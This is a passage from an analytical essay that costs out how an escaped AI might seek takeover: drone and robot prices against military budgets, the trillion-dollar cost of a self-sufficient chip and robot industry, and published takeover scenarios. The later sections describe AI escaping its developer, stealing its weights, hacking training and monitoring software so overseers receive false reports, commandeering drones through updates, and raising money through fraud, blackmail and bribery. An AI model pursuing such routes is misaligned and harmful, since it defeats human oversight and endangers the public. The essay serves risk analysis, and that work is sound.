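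Simultaneous attacks would give defenders less time to learn, and attacks on electricity and communications would make everything else harder to repair. otto.barten and Martin imagine an AI launching such attacks soon after it escapes from its developer. It would cause chaos and extort money, then pay or blackmail people to build robots or do other work for it. The later steps of this thought experiment are the difficult ones, because the AI would have to keep its own computers running through the collapse and be better prepared than armies, police forces and local strongmen to take charge afterwards.

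An AI might attack even if it had little chance of winning. As otto.barten and Martin point out, an AI that expects its developer to shut it down or delete it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. If causing harm costs little, such an AI could do a great deal of damage without ever coming close to taking control.

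## What drones and robots cost beside defence budgets

An AI that could only cause damage would still face the people who want to switch it off. It might hope to defeat them with enough machines of its own. In the Russia-Ukraine war, drones that cost a few hundred dollars have destroyed tanks that cost millions, so a powerful army might seem cheap for an AI to buy.

### What the machines cost

The most common attack drone in that war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with four propellers, flown by a pilot wearing goggles that show its camera's view. Most FPV drones fly into their target and explode. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) puts the cost at about $500 a flight, based on the author's six months in a Ukrainian drone team.

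Official plans suggest a similar price. In *The Ministry of Defence plans to procure 4.5 million FPV drones* (2025), Ukraine's defence ministry said it would spend over 110 billion hryvnias on drones that year, which the Kyiv Independent (2025) converts to $2.6 billion. If all of that went to the 4.5 million FPV drones, each would cost about $580. Ukrinform's *Ukraine to allocate over UAH 44B for FPV drone purchases* gives a smaller sum for FPV drones alone, which comes to about $230 each if it covers the same 4.5 million.

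The United States expects to pay more. It plans to buy small attack drones at $5,000 each, with the price falling to $2,300 as orders grow, according to Lopez (2025) in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. The plan would spend $1 billion over two years on about 340,000 drones, an average of $2,900 each.

The prices differ partly because the United States wants to avoid Chinese parts. According to *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, China supplies about 80 percent of the world market for small drones with several propellers, and some parts from elsewhere cost up to ten times as much. An AI could pay Ukrainian prices only if it or a helper could buy from Chinese suppliers.

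Drones that fly further cost more. The Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia now builds, has a range of about 2,000 kilometres. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the American research institute CSIS, uses a price of $35,000 and cites estimates from $20,000 to $80,000. The KSE Institute (2025), part of the Kyiv School of Economics, says such drones can cost up to $200,000, while interceptor drones, which destroy other drones, start at $800.

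Walking robots are on sale too. The Chinese company Unitree launched its G1 humanoid at $16,000 in 2024, and the American company Boston Dynamics launched its four-legged Spot at $74,500 in 2020.

| Machine | Price | Number that $1 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone, Ukraine | $500 | 2 million |
| Interceptor drone, cheapest | $800 | 1.25 million |
| Small attack drone, American plan | $2,900 | 340,000 |
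| G1 humanoid, at launch | $16,000 | 62,500 |
| Shahed-type drone | $35,000 | 29,000 |
| Spot four-legged robot, at launch | $74,500 | 13,400 |

An order for 2 million FPV drones would be hard to fill and could not be kept secret. Estimates of how many Ukraine made in 2025 range from just over 2 million to 4.5 million. The lower figure is from *Game of drones* (2025), by the Polish research institute OSW, and the higher is from Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army. Tollast reports that the three leading American makers of such drones were together producing about 48,000 a year in mid-2025. At that rate, they would need more than 40 years to make 2 million.

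### How far $1 billion goes

Governments spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks military spending. The United States spent a third of that.

| | Military spending, 2025 | Time taken to spend $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| World | $2,887 billion | 3 hours |
| United States | $954 billion | 9 hours |
| Ukraine | $84.1 billion | 4 days |
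| Poland | $46.8 billion | 8 days |
| Netherlands | $28.9 billion | 13 days |
| Sweden | $16.5 billion | 22 days |
| Iraq | $6.4 billion | 8 weeks |

Governments could spend only part of these budgets on fighting an AI, because much of the money goes on things like salaries and pensions. But they could also use the weapons they bought in earlier years, which these budgets don't include.

A fairer comparison is with a wartime country's spending on drones alone. Ukraine signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026) converts this to about $8 billion. An AI's $1 billion would cover about three weeks of contracts at that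 rate.

### What the unit price leaves out

Jajcay's $500 covers only the materials each flight uses up. The AI would also need radio equipment, vehicles, places to store and launch the drones, and people to fit the explosives and load the vehicles. If all this doubled the cost, $1 billion would buy 1 million drones instead of 2 million.

Many of those drones would never reach a target. Jajcay found that about a quarter had a fault that kept them on the ground. OSW cites estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target, largely because of armour and jamming, which drowns out the drone's radio control signals.

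| | At $500 each | At $2,900 each |
|---|---|---|
| All the money spent on drones | 2,000,000 | 340,000 |
| Half the money spent on support (assumed) | 1,000,000 | 170,000 |
| Drones that can take off | 750,000 | 128,000 |
| Targets destroyed | 150,000 to 300,000 | 26,000 to 51,000 |

The right-hand column may be too low, since the American drones might be more reliable. Jajcay's team hit its target on 43 percent of flights, which fits the left-hand column because a hit does not always destroy the target. But most of its flights were against targets that another weapon had already struck. A mortar shell could often have done the same job for less than $100.

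Ukraine's drone forces give a more favourable estimate of $850 on average to damage one target, so $1 billion would damage about 1.2 million targets. The estimate includes targets that were damaged but not destroyed, and it may leave out most of the supporting costs.

An army can use up 1 million drones in less than five months. Ukraine's forces used an average of more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to Molloy. The KSE Institute reports that Ukraine struck at least 215,000 targets with drones in the summer of 2025, about as many as the AI could destroy with its $1 billion. Russia kept attacking despite these losses.

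An AI could reduce some of these losses. It could fly the drones itself instead of using pilots, whose basic course in Ukraine takes about five weeks. But an AI on a distant computer would need a radio link to each drone, and enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of the flights by Jajcay's team. A drone could instead carry its own computer and finish the attack alone. Ukrainian companies already sell equipment that guides a drone over the last few hundred metres, though OSW judged in 2025 that the technology needed more work before wide use. If every drone that took off destroyed its target, the AI could destroy 750,000 targets with its $1 billion.

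Range is another problem, because Jajcay's team operated within about 10 kilometres of its targets. To threaten a whole country with FPV drones, an AI would need launch sites all over it. Shahed-type drones have the range to avoid this, but CSIS found that fewer than 10 percent of them hit their target. At $35,000 per drone, that is about $350,000 per target hit, so $1 billion would hit fewer than 3,000 targets. Russia launched over 14,700 long-range attack drones at Ukraine in the 27 months to December 2024. They would have cost about $515 million at the same price, and Ukraine did not surrender.

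### How much numbers are worth

A large number of weak machines can sometimes beat a smaller number of strong ones. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out a rule for this during the First World War. Suppose that two sides have A and B machines, that each of A's machines destroys enemy machines at a rate α, and that each of B's does so at a rate β. Then:

- A's numbers fall at the rate βB
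- B's numbers fall at the rate αA.

It follows that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle, so side A wins a fight to the finish if αA² is greater than βB². This is Lanchester's square law, under which fighting strength equals quality times the square of numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger side both does more damage and spreads the damage it suffers over more machines. A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs machines nine times as good to match its opponent.

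The law makes low prices very valuable. A side that pays $500 for a drone gets almost six times as many for its money as a side that pays $2,900. If the drones are equally good, it has about 35 times the fighting strength. But the law also favours the side with the larger budget. If Poland spent its whole annual military budget on the same machines as an AI with $1 billion, it would have 47 times as many and about 2,200 times the strength.

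However, the law fits exploding drones badly. It squares the number of machines because it assumes that every machine that survives keeps firing. An FPV drone can attack only once, so twice as many drones would hit roughly twice as many targets. The law also assumes that everyone can fight at once, but Jajcay describes up to a dozen teams sharing a handful of radio frequencies and sometimes waiting half an hour for one to become free. In such conditions extra drones add little, and a jammer that covers the area can stop a thousand radio-controlled drones as easily as ten.

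Sometimes numbers matter even more than the law implies. Suppose a city can shoot down 90 drones a night. If the enemy sends 100, 10 get through, but if it sends 200, 110 get through. CSIS notes that Russia uses Shaheds partly to overload Ukraine's air defences in this way.

Lanchester's equations also leave out reinforcements, surrender and the reasons people fight. An AI with better machines might win a battle, as the equations predict, and then face an opponent that had built more machines in the meantime.

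### The strike on Russia's air bases

The most famous success of cheap drones in this war came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service attacked several air bases deep inside Russia. In the operation, called Spiderweb, trucks carried the drones, hidden in wooden structures, close to the bases. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, says the drones caused billions of dollars of damage.

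Ukraine said it had used 117 drones, hit 41 aircraft and done $7 billion of damage. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Russia acknowledged that some aircraft had caught fire but said it would repair the damage. The damage is hard to price even if we know which aircraft burned, because Russia no longer builds some of these bombers.

The drones were a tiny part of what the operation required. At $500 each, 117 of them would cost $58,500, which even the AI in the invented example could afford with its $100,000. At the American price of $5,000 each, they would cost $585,000. But Ukraine also spent about a year and a half preparing the attack, and it had an intelligence service to run it and a way to get the drones into Russia. The bombers were also unusually good targets because they were large, hard to replace and parked in the open.

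Spiderweb weakened Russia's bomber force without stopping its missile attacks, and the war went on.

### Why cheap drones have not won the war

Drones now cause about 80 percent of battlefield casualties in Ukraine, according to Molloy. The war is still in its fifth year, partly because drones are cheap for both sides. When Ukraine relied on radio-controlled drones, Russia deployed thousands of jammers. From early 2025, Russia also widely used drones controlled through a long optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect. OSW says these helped Russia push Ukrainian troops out of its Kursk region, and Ukraine then began to field its own.

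Defence has become cheaper as well. Shooting down a Shahed drone with an air defence missile that costs $400,000 to $1 million is wasteful, but an interceptor drone may cost a few thousand dollars or less. The KSE Institute estimates that the interceptors Ukraine uses against Russian reconnaissance drones cost about a tenth as much as the drones they destroy. An AI that attacked with cheap drones would face governments that could buy cheap interceptors, and most of those governments would have far more money than the AI.

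Cheap drones have been most effective at keeping an enemy out of an area. Ukraine's sea drones forced the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea, which reopened Ukrainian ports to merchant ships. On land, about a dozen drone operators can hold several kilometres of front that dozens of soldiers used to defend. *Precise Mass in Action*, an article in RUSI's journal, argues that Ukraine's long-range drones show that such weapons can also have a strategic effect on the country they attack. An AI might use cheap drones to keep people away from a data centre.

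To take control of a country, an AI would also have to occupy cities, guard prisoners and keep power stations running, none of which an exploding drone can do. Ukraine has started to use ground robots, mostly to carry supplies through areas too dangerous for drivers. But Euromaidan Press counts only 1,028 delivered through the state's purchasing systems by mid-2026, and the KSE Institute says ground robots need much more careful planning than aircraft do.

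Humanoid robots might eventually do this work. If Unitree could fill the order, $1 billion would buy 62,500 of its G1 robots at the launch price, about a fifth of the number of soldiers and police the Afghan government had in the year it fell. The G1 runs for only about two hours on a charge and was not designed to fight, so a robot soldier would cost much more.

### Taking control of machines that others have bought

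All these prices matter much less if the AI can use someone else's machines. Buying and commandeering differ in what they require:

- To buy machines, an AI needs money, a willing seller, somebody to take delivery, and a place to keep and maintain the machines until it uses them. It also has to avoid suspicion during that time.
- To commandeer machines, it needs them to obey software that it can control, or people who will pass on its orders. It then has to keep control after the owners notice, while the machines still depend on other people for fuel, ammunition and repairs.

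Commandeering saves the purchase price and also weakens the AI's opponents, because they lose the machines that it gains.

How much an AI could take this way depends on how armies manage their software. Tollast says that in March 2022, users of drones made by DJI, a Chinese company, complained that an update stopped them from undoing automatic software updates. A manufacturer can change how its products behave long after selling them, and so could an AI that controlled its updates. DJI claimed in late 2024 that 400,000 of its farm drones were in use worldwide.

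But owners can resist by rewriting the software, as Ukrainian and Russian soldiers did on their DJI drones, by one account 40 times in two years. Ukraine's drone forces also use more than 250 models, which makes training and repairs harder but means that no single update could reach them all. And most FPV drones need a person to fit a battery and an explosive charge before they can be used, so an AI that controlled their software might still have no way to launch them.

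Most warships, tanks and aircraft have crews, who can refuse orders or disconnect equipment. An AI therefore could not take control of the American military, which costs $954 billion a year, just by breaking into its computers. This protection will shrink as armies replace crews with software to save lives and make up for shortages of soldiers.

An AI might not have to break in. In 2025 human operators in Ukraine still decided whether to strike, but OSW thought it only a matter of time before drones did so. Since March 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry has also used battlefield data to rank the drones it might buy, partly to reduce human influence over the choice, although the General Staff still draws up the final list. An AI trusted to run such systems could steer a government towards buying, at its own expense, machines that the AI could control. If people later tried to stop the AI, the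 outcome would depend on whether soldiers could still disable those machines by hand.

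## What an independent industrial base would cost

An AI that had lost human cooperation, or had killed the people who might cooperate, would have to run its own mines, power stations, chip factories and repair shops. Any machines it had seized would still break down, and their owners would not keep sending it fuel and spare parts. An independent industrial base would cost more than anything else an AI might need, because each of these industries depends on many others.

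Cotra describes the end point as a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Robots would first have to repair the power lines and buildings that keep existing chips running. To grow, the AIs would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers, and build data centres and power stations. Cotra says today's AIs clearly lack the abilities this would require.

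### How much an industry must make for itself

An industry's closure is the share of its own inputs that it can make. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a factory with 100 percent closure makes all of its own parts and all the tools needed to make them.

If an industry uses inputs worth X a year and makes a share c of them itself (its closure), it has to get the remaining (1 − c)X from outside. With 99 percent closure and $100 billion of inputs a year, an AI would have to buy $1 billion worth a year.

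But the industry may be unable to run without that last 1 percent. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), in a report for the American chip industry's trade association, give the example of C4F6, a gas used to etch memory chips. Chipmakers bought only about $250 million of it in 2019, nearly 90 percent from suppliers in Japan, Russia and South Korea. Losing one of those suppliers could cost the makers of one kind of memory chip $10 billion to $18 billion in sales, because a factory set up for C4F6 cannot switch to another gas.

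Space engineers have thought about closure for decades, because a factory on the Moon could not easily get parts from Earth. Freitas (1981) outlined a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed", but nobody has built one. Space Settlement Progress' *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement* describes a more recent project, led by the engineer Alex Ellery, that would at first bring electronic circuits, motors and sensors from Earth, which the team calls "vitamins". An AI that ran on chips and worked through robots would depend heavily on these parts.

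### What the main parts cost

A factory that can start about 20,000 wafers a month of the most advanced chips costs $25 billion to $35 billion to build and equip, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*. TSMC, the leading maker of such chips, plans to spend $265 billion on 12 American facilities (US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026)). That averages $22 billion each, including some plants that only package chips.

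One such factory would make far more chips than a small population of AIs could use. A wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, so 20,000 wafers a month would produce around 14 million chips a year, including faulty ones. That is about eight times as many as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. But an AI could not save much by building at a tenth of the scale, because even a small factory would need most of the same equipment and inputs. Varas and colleagues count over 50 classes of equipment and as many as 300 inputs in chipmaking.

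The most famous of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print patterns on the wafer. A standard one costs about $180 million, according to *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* (Tom's Hardware), and the newest kind costs up to $400 million, according to *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (Ars Technica, 2026). Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. It invested $8 billion to bring the technology into production, after decades of research by others. Each machine contains about 100,000 parts from over 5,000 suppliers. An AI with $180 million could perhaps buy one, but it would still depend on ASML and its suppliers to repair or replace it.

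We can estimate the cost of a data centre from chip rents. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of data centres ran that stock of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 920,000 per gigawatt. At the long-term rents given earlier, of $1.30 to $1.60 an hour, one gigawatt of chips would bring in $10 billion to $13 billion a year, or $42 billion to $64 billion over a contract of four or five years. The owner has to pay for the chips, building and electricity out of this and still make a profit, so a one-gigawatt data centre itself probably costs around $50 billion or somewhat less.

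Electricity is cheaper, but the cost depends on how independent the supply has to be. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, US, cost about $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts, or $16 billion per gigawatt. Gas-fired power stations cost much less to build, but an AI would also need wells and pipelines.

Floor space is the best guide to what robot factories would cost. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, calculates that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories as large as Tesla's in Texas. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has said that investment in that factory will eventually exceed $10 billion. If each robot factory cost as much, 20 would cost over $200 billion. This may be too high, because Tesla also makes batteries at the Texas factory.

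| Item | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Advanced chip factory, including its lithography machines | $25 billion to $35 billion |
| One-gigawatt data centre, including chips | $40 billion to $60 billion |
| One gigawatt of nuclear power | $16 billion |
| Factory for 500,000 humanoid robots a year | $10 billion |
| One of each | $91 billion to $121 billion |

The total is about a million times the money the AI had in the invented example. That much money would buy a large collection of factories, but they would all stop running without supplies from elsewhere.

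### The trillion-dollar estimate

The best-known estimate of the cost of a self-sufficient chip industry is about $1 trillion. Varas and colleagues estimated that giving each major region a complete supply chain, large enough for all the chips it used in 2019, would have taken $900 billion to $1.2 trillion of extra investment, plus an extra $45 billion to $125 billion a year in running costs. Chip prices would have been 35 to 65 percent higher. The consulting firm BCG, which did the original analysis, gives almost the same range in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024).

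An AI might need less than this, because the estimate covers several parallel supply chains that make chips for cars and telephones as well as data centres. The industry association also opposed national self-sufficiency, so a high figure helped its case. Varas and colleagues estimated that making all the chips the United States uses would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. Replacing only Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost $350 billion and take at least three years.

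An AI could also use older chips. The McKinsey Global Institute says that many more companies can make 28-nanometre chips, which are less demanding to make than the newest ones. It models a factory in Taiwan producing 400,000 wafers of these chips a year at an average cost of roughly $3,000 each over the factory's lifetime, or about $1.2 billion a year. Older chips need more electricity for the same work, so some of the saving would go on power stations. The factories that make them also buy specialised equipment from a small number of suppliers.

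However, the trillion-dollar estimate covers only a chip industry. It assumes that the rest of the economy will provide electricity, roads, steel, workers and housing. An AI without human cooperation would need robots to replace the workers and would have to supply nearly everything else on that list itself. The full cost could therefore be several trillion dollars.

### How many robots it would need, and how soon

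In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to keep AIs running today, and Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, broadly agrees.

Suppose the AI needs the labor of 40 million full-time workers, and a robot working around the clock can replace four of them. The AI would then need 10 million robots. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* puts the cost of a humanoid robot at about $100,000, so 10 million would cost $1 trillion. (The G1 is cheaper, but it is the size of a child.) Todd assumes that costs fall by 20 percent each time production doubles. Going from 10,000 robots a year to 10 million takes about ten doublings, which would cut the price to about $11,000 and the total to $110 billion. These robots would also have to be far more capable than today's.

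Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They do not trust this trend, because the numbers are small and most customers buy the robots for research or publicity. So they ask what would happen if robots became good enough at the end of 2027 for demand to jump. They answer the question in two ways:

- In the most comparable historical cases, including American fighter planes in the Second World War, a sudden need made yearly growth 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast. Growth like that would bring production to between 10 million and 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.
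- The supply of parts points to a lower number. Each robot needs precise gearboxes, called reducers, in its joints. Current suppliers make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if they sold to nobody else. Allowing time to expand this supply and build factories, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 million to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 million to 10 million plausible.

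Money alone could not speed up the building of an industrial base much. In the fastest cases, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China, while in most Western countries it takes two years or more. During the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government spending.

An AI that needed 10 million robots might have to replace them often. Lee argues that humanoid robots are not close to matching the human body in reliability, durability or maintenance cost. If each robot wore out in a year, the AI would have to replace 10 million every year, which is the top of the range that Denain and Rivière call plausible for the whole world.

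Their forecast also assumes that people run the factories. To make 10 million humanoids a year, they expect it would take about 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them. They mostly leave out robots that build other robots, which could speed up production after the first few waves.

### If factories could build factories

Once robots can do all the work, an industry can grow by building its own machines instead of buying them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such an industry could grow, assuming that AI can do all the work people do, including physical work through robots, but that technology is otherwise unchanged.

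His method, input-output analysis, relies on government tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He uses them to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. He finds that physical output would double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it makes, and because new factories are of little use without new workers. If the automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

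Growth like this would greatly reduce the money an AI needed at the start. A fully closed base worth $100 billion that doubled every year would be worth $1.6 trillion after four years, and the AI would have to pay for only the first $100 billion. But this calculation assumes that the base includes all 402 industries and that they can supply one another. A $100 billion base that could not make its own lithography machines or etching gas would have to keep buying them, and if nobody would sell, it would stop growing and start to wear out.

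Binder also expects a slow start, because the world has few suitable robots and few of the machines that make them. Total output would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four. If some tasks can't be automated, he argues, people can move to them from other jobs. If robots could do 19 of every 20 tasks, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is a good answer for an economy with people in it, but an AI that had lost human cooperation would have no one to do the tasks its robots could not.

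Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, think growth could become much faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide the industrial explosion into three phases: AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce without human help, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They discuss the case for output doubling every week. An earlier Forethought article, *The industrial explosion*, uses an analogy with living things to estimate that robots could double in days or weeks at the fastest. One reader replied that biology should set a minimum speed, not a maximum.

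Doubling every week would require machines that nobody knows how to build, whereas Binder's estimate uses 2017 production methods. The first of Forethought's phases is the most relevant to an AI in the near future. In that phase, AI could make industry much more productive by directing human workers, but industry would still stop if they walked out.

### Whether an AI can attack the industry it depends on

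This dependence seems to offer some protection. Cotra points out that if AIs killed everyone before they were self-sufficient, they would destroy themselves too. An AI that planned ahead would therefore wait, and if it had to wait decades, people would have a long time to discover its aims.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at less than 10 percent, and his median is 50 years. Part of his reason is that simpler machines have spread slowly. Six years ago he saw delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company that makes them has grown since then, but the robots are still not everywhere.

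They also disagree about unwritten knowledge, which was a serious obstacle in biological weapons programmes. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that chip production is so profitable that companies will already have trained AIs in much of this work, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by experiment. Her first reply assumes that the AI waits for companies to automate the factories, so it doesn't apply to an AI that attacks next year.

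Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposing view, that the AI doesn't need its own industry because it can use ours. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could run on human computers, take control of existing industrial machines, and use existing robots to build better robot factories until it could do without people. It adds that humans built a technological civilisation from nothing, so a superintelligence that began with modern industry should find it easier.

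That comparison leaves out how long humans took and the fact that no richer civilisation was trying to stop them. An AI would start with much better equipment, but people would own that equipment and could switch it off. Still, the main point stands that depending on an industry is a reason not to destroy it, but not a reason to avoid taking control of it. Cotra agrees that AIs might take over and hold power while people still did essential physical work.

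The AI would then have to keep those people working, and how hard that would be depends on how many it needed. Lee can imagine a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do, but he doubts they would tolerate it. Cotra says that if AIs needed only hundreds or thousands of people, a few volunteers or coerced workers would be enough. At the salaries quoted earlier for software engineers, 1,000 skilled people would cost $100 million to $200 million a year. Lee thinks the number will not fall that low soon, because the jobs robots cannot do are spread around the world. If an AI needs a mineral from Chile, for example, someone has to be at the mine to do those jobs.

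Tens of millions of people already do this work for their ordinary wages. They could not all be volunteers, but most of them would not need to know what the AI was planning. A power station worker who keeps the grid running for hospitals and homes also keeps it running for the AI. If people found out, they could threaten to stop work, but stopping would cut off their own electricity too.

### Who would pay, and when

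If an AI must have its own industry before it can move against people, then C, the money needed for the route, includes the cost of building that industry. C would then be at least $100 billion and perhaps several trillion, so an AI working alone would almost certainly fail for lack of money. It would also have trouble staying hidden, since only a handful of companies buy ASML's most advanced machines and ASML knows who they are.

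But companies are already building much of this industry for their own reasons. The McKinsey Global Institute expects about $1 trillion of investment in chips through 2030. TSMC alone plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Cotra expects AI developers, chipmakers and equipment makers to automate their work as soon as they can, and Binder expects investors to spend heavily on robots once AI can control them. A government might pay as well, since Davidson and MacAskill suggest that an authoritarian state that lost the race to advanced AI could still build industry faster than its rivals.

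An AI could take control of the factories after all these people had paid for them. It would need patience and access instead of money. Waiting would be risky, because the AI's developer might discover its aims, retrain it or replace it with a newer model that had different goals. The factories' owners might also keep the AI away from the controls, or insist on human staff who could shut the factories down.

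If the AI takes over first and builds its industry afterwards, it can seize what it needs, so C no longer includes the cost of that industry. But it would have to hold on to power while it still needed people, which could be several years at Binder's pace, or decades if Lee is right about robots. During that time, the people who repaired its power stations could sabotage them.

The worst case for the AI would be to lose human cooperation suddenly, for example by starting a war that wrecked the economy. Its chips might last for years, but they would need electricity every day. It could store spare chips and parts in advance, which would be much cheaper than building factories to make them, but the supply would have to last until its robots could produce replacements. Money would be of little use by then, because few people would have anything left to sell.

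## The argument that takeover needs almost no money

An AI that could take over with a few laboratory orders would never have to build its own industry first. In several well-known scenarios the AI pays for very little, and the reasoning behind them goes like this:

1. At least one route to takeover requires few purchases.
2. A capable enough AI could find that route and carry it out.
3. It could get whatever else it needed through access, persuasion or theft.
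4. It could do all this before anyone stopped it.
5. So financial frictions would barely matter.

If the four premises are true of a particular AI, a law against AIs owning property will not stop it. But they could be false of a weaker AI, so a lot depends on how capable an AI must be to count as "capable enough".

### Who pays in the scenarios

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a takeover in four phases in his book *Superintelligence*. As *Superintelligence 8* summarises them, researchers first build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then takes over most of that work and becomes far more intelligent. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping from human control if it has to. Finally, it carries out its plan openly. Its developers pay for at least the first phase, and presumably the second.

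One of the "superpowers" Bostrom thinks an AI might develop is economic productivity, which would let it raise money for the takeover. To count as a superpower, an ability has to substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. A bank's identity checks would be unlikely to stop an AI that was better at making money than everyone else put together.

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave an example that requires far fewer purchases. An AI that has suddenly become far more intelligent than people works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs. It sends its designs to laboratories that make them to order, then pays someone to combine what arrives, or tricks them into doing it. The result is crude molecular machines, which build better ones. Yudkowsky imagined the first steps taking about a week. The AI in the invented example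 could probably pay for these steps out of its $100,000.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a longer story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company named Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours to work on mathematical problems, and Sable spends part of that time working out how to get free. If the GPUs were H100s, renting them at $2.74 to $3.92 an hour each would cost Galvanic, not Sable, $9 million to $13 million. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's estimate that a person would need 14,000 years to think as many thoughts as Sable.

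Galvanic then sells access to Sable to large companies, which run it on their own computers. Sable steals a copy of its own weights and obtains 2,000 GPUs. It earns money as a remote freelancer, befriends lonely people, bribes researchers and has a human helper put some advanced robots in a barn. Later it secretly causes a pandemic. The survivors devote every GPU in the world to a smaller version of Sable, because it can design treatments, and they build humanoid robots to replace the workers who have died. The AI becomes superintelligent and invents its molecular machines only at the end, three years after leaving the laboratory, when people have already paid for most of what it needed.

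Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the post about Alice, described a route that requires even fewer purchases in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, his conversation with Patel. In his main scenario, the AIs hack the computers they already run on, including the software that people use to train and monitor them, so they don't need to escape. People receive good reports and keep building chip factories, robots and automated armies. Eventually, a government's army disobeys its orders. In the first part of the conversation, Shulman said he expected a very large company or group of companies to be running these AIs, possibly with government funding.

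The AI 2027 scenario ends similarly in one of its two versions. The American and Chinese governments, each afraid of losing to the other, let AIs build and run large numbers of factories and robots.

| Scenario | What the AI buys | What it gets without paying | Capability assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Whatever it chooses, with money it earns | Its developer's computing power | Powers greater than those of the rest of the world combined |
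| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Laboratory orders, perhaps one helper | Its developer's computing power | Designing molecular machines with hardly any experiments |
| Sable | Helpers, bribes, laboratory work | Customers' computers, later the world's GPUs and robots | Hacking, deception and biology well beyond human experts |
| AI 2027 | Almost nothing | Factories and robots that governments approve | Planning better than governments while keeping their trust |
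| Shulman | Almost nothing | Data centres, factories, automated armies | Defeating every control on it without anyone noticing |

### Whether these routes are really so cheap

Sable needs much more money than its reputation suggests. Renting 2,000 H100s for a year would cost $48 million to $69 million. Its weights are 8 terabytes, so by Dean's figures it would need about 90 H100s just to load them once, at $2 million to $3 million a year. Sable gets its chips through some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverting others' computers. The story therefore assumes that K, the money or equivalent an AI can raise, is large enough, without showing that C, the cost of the route, is small.

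This matters because people can influence K. For example, employers could check that a remote worker is a real person, and banks could freeze the proceeds of fraud. But Sable has several ways to get each thing it needs, so closing one would help only if the others were already closed or too slow.

Persuasion is supposed to reduce the money needed even further. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from the online supplement to the book about Sable, argues that an AI could get help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people. It notes that many users demanded GPT-4o back when OpenAI withdrew it, and that a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. Neither model was trying to recruit anyone, so one that tried might do better. But these people risked at most a wasted evening, whereas hiding stolen computers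 for an AI is a crime, and some of the people it asked would report it.

Hiring strangers for small jobs may be easier. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes Rentahuman.ai, a website where AI systems can find people to do physical tasks. The founder said it had 10,000 users within 48 hours, though The Decoder thought the site was probably a joke. The site pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, so an AI might not need a bank account to use a site like this, though it would still need the stablecoins.

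Shulman told Patel that an AI could not build an army on the scale of a nation's by stealing tens of billions of dollars. He thinks the money would let it hire people, including criminals, for quiet jobs under false pretences. Theft might therefore pay for a takeover that needs a few dozen helpers, but not for one that needs a large share of the world's factories.

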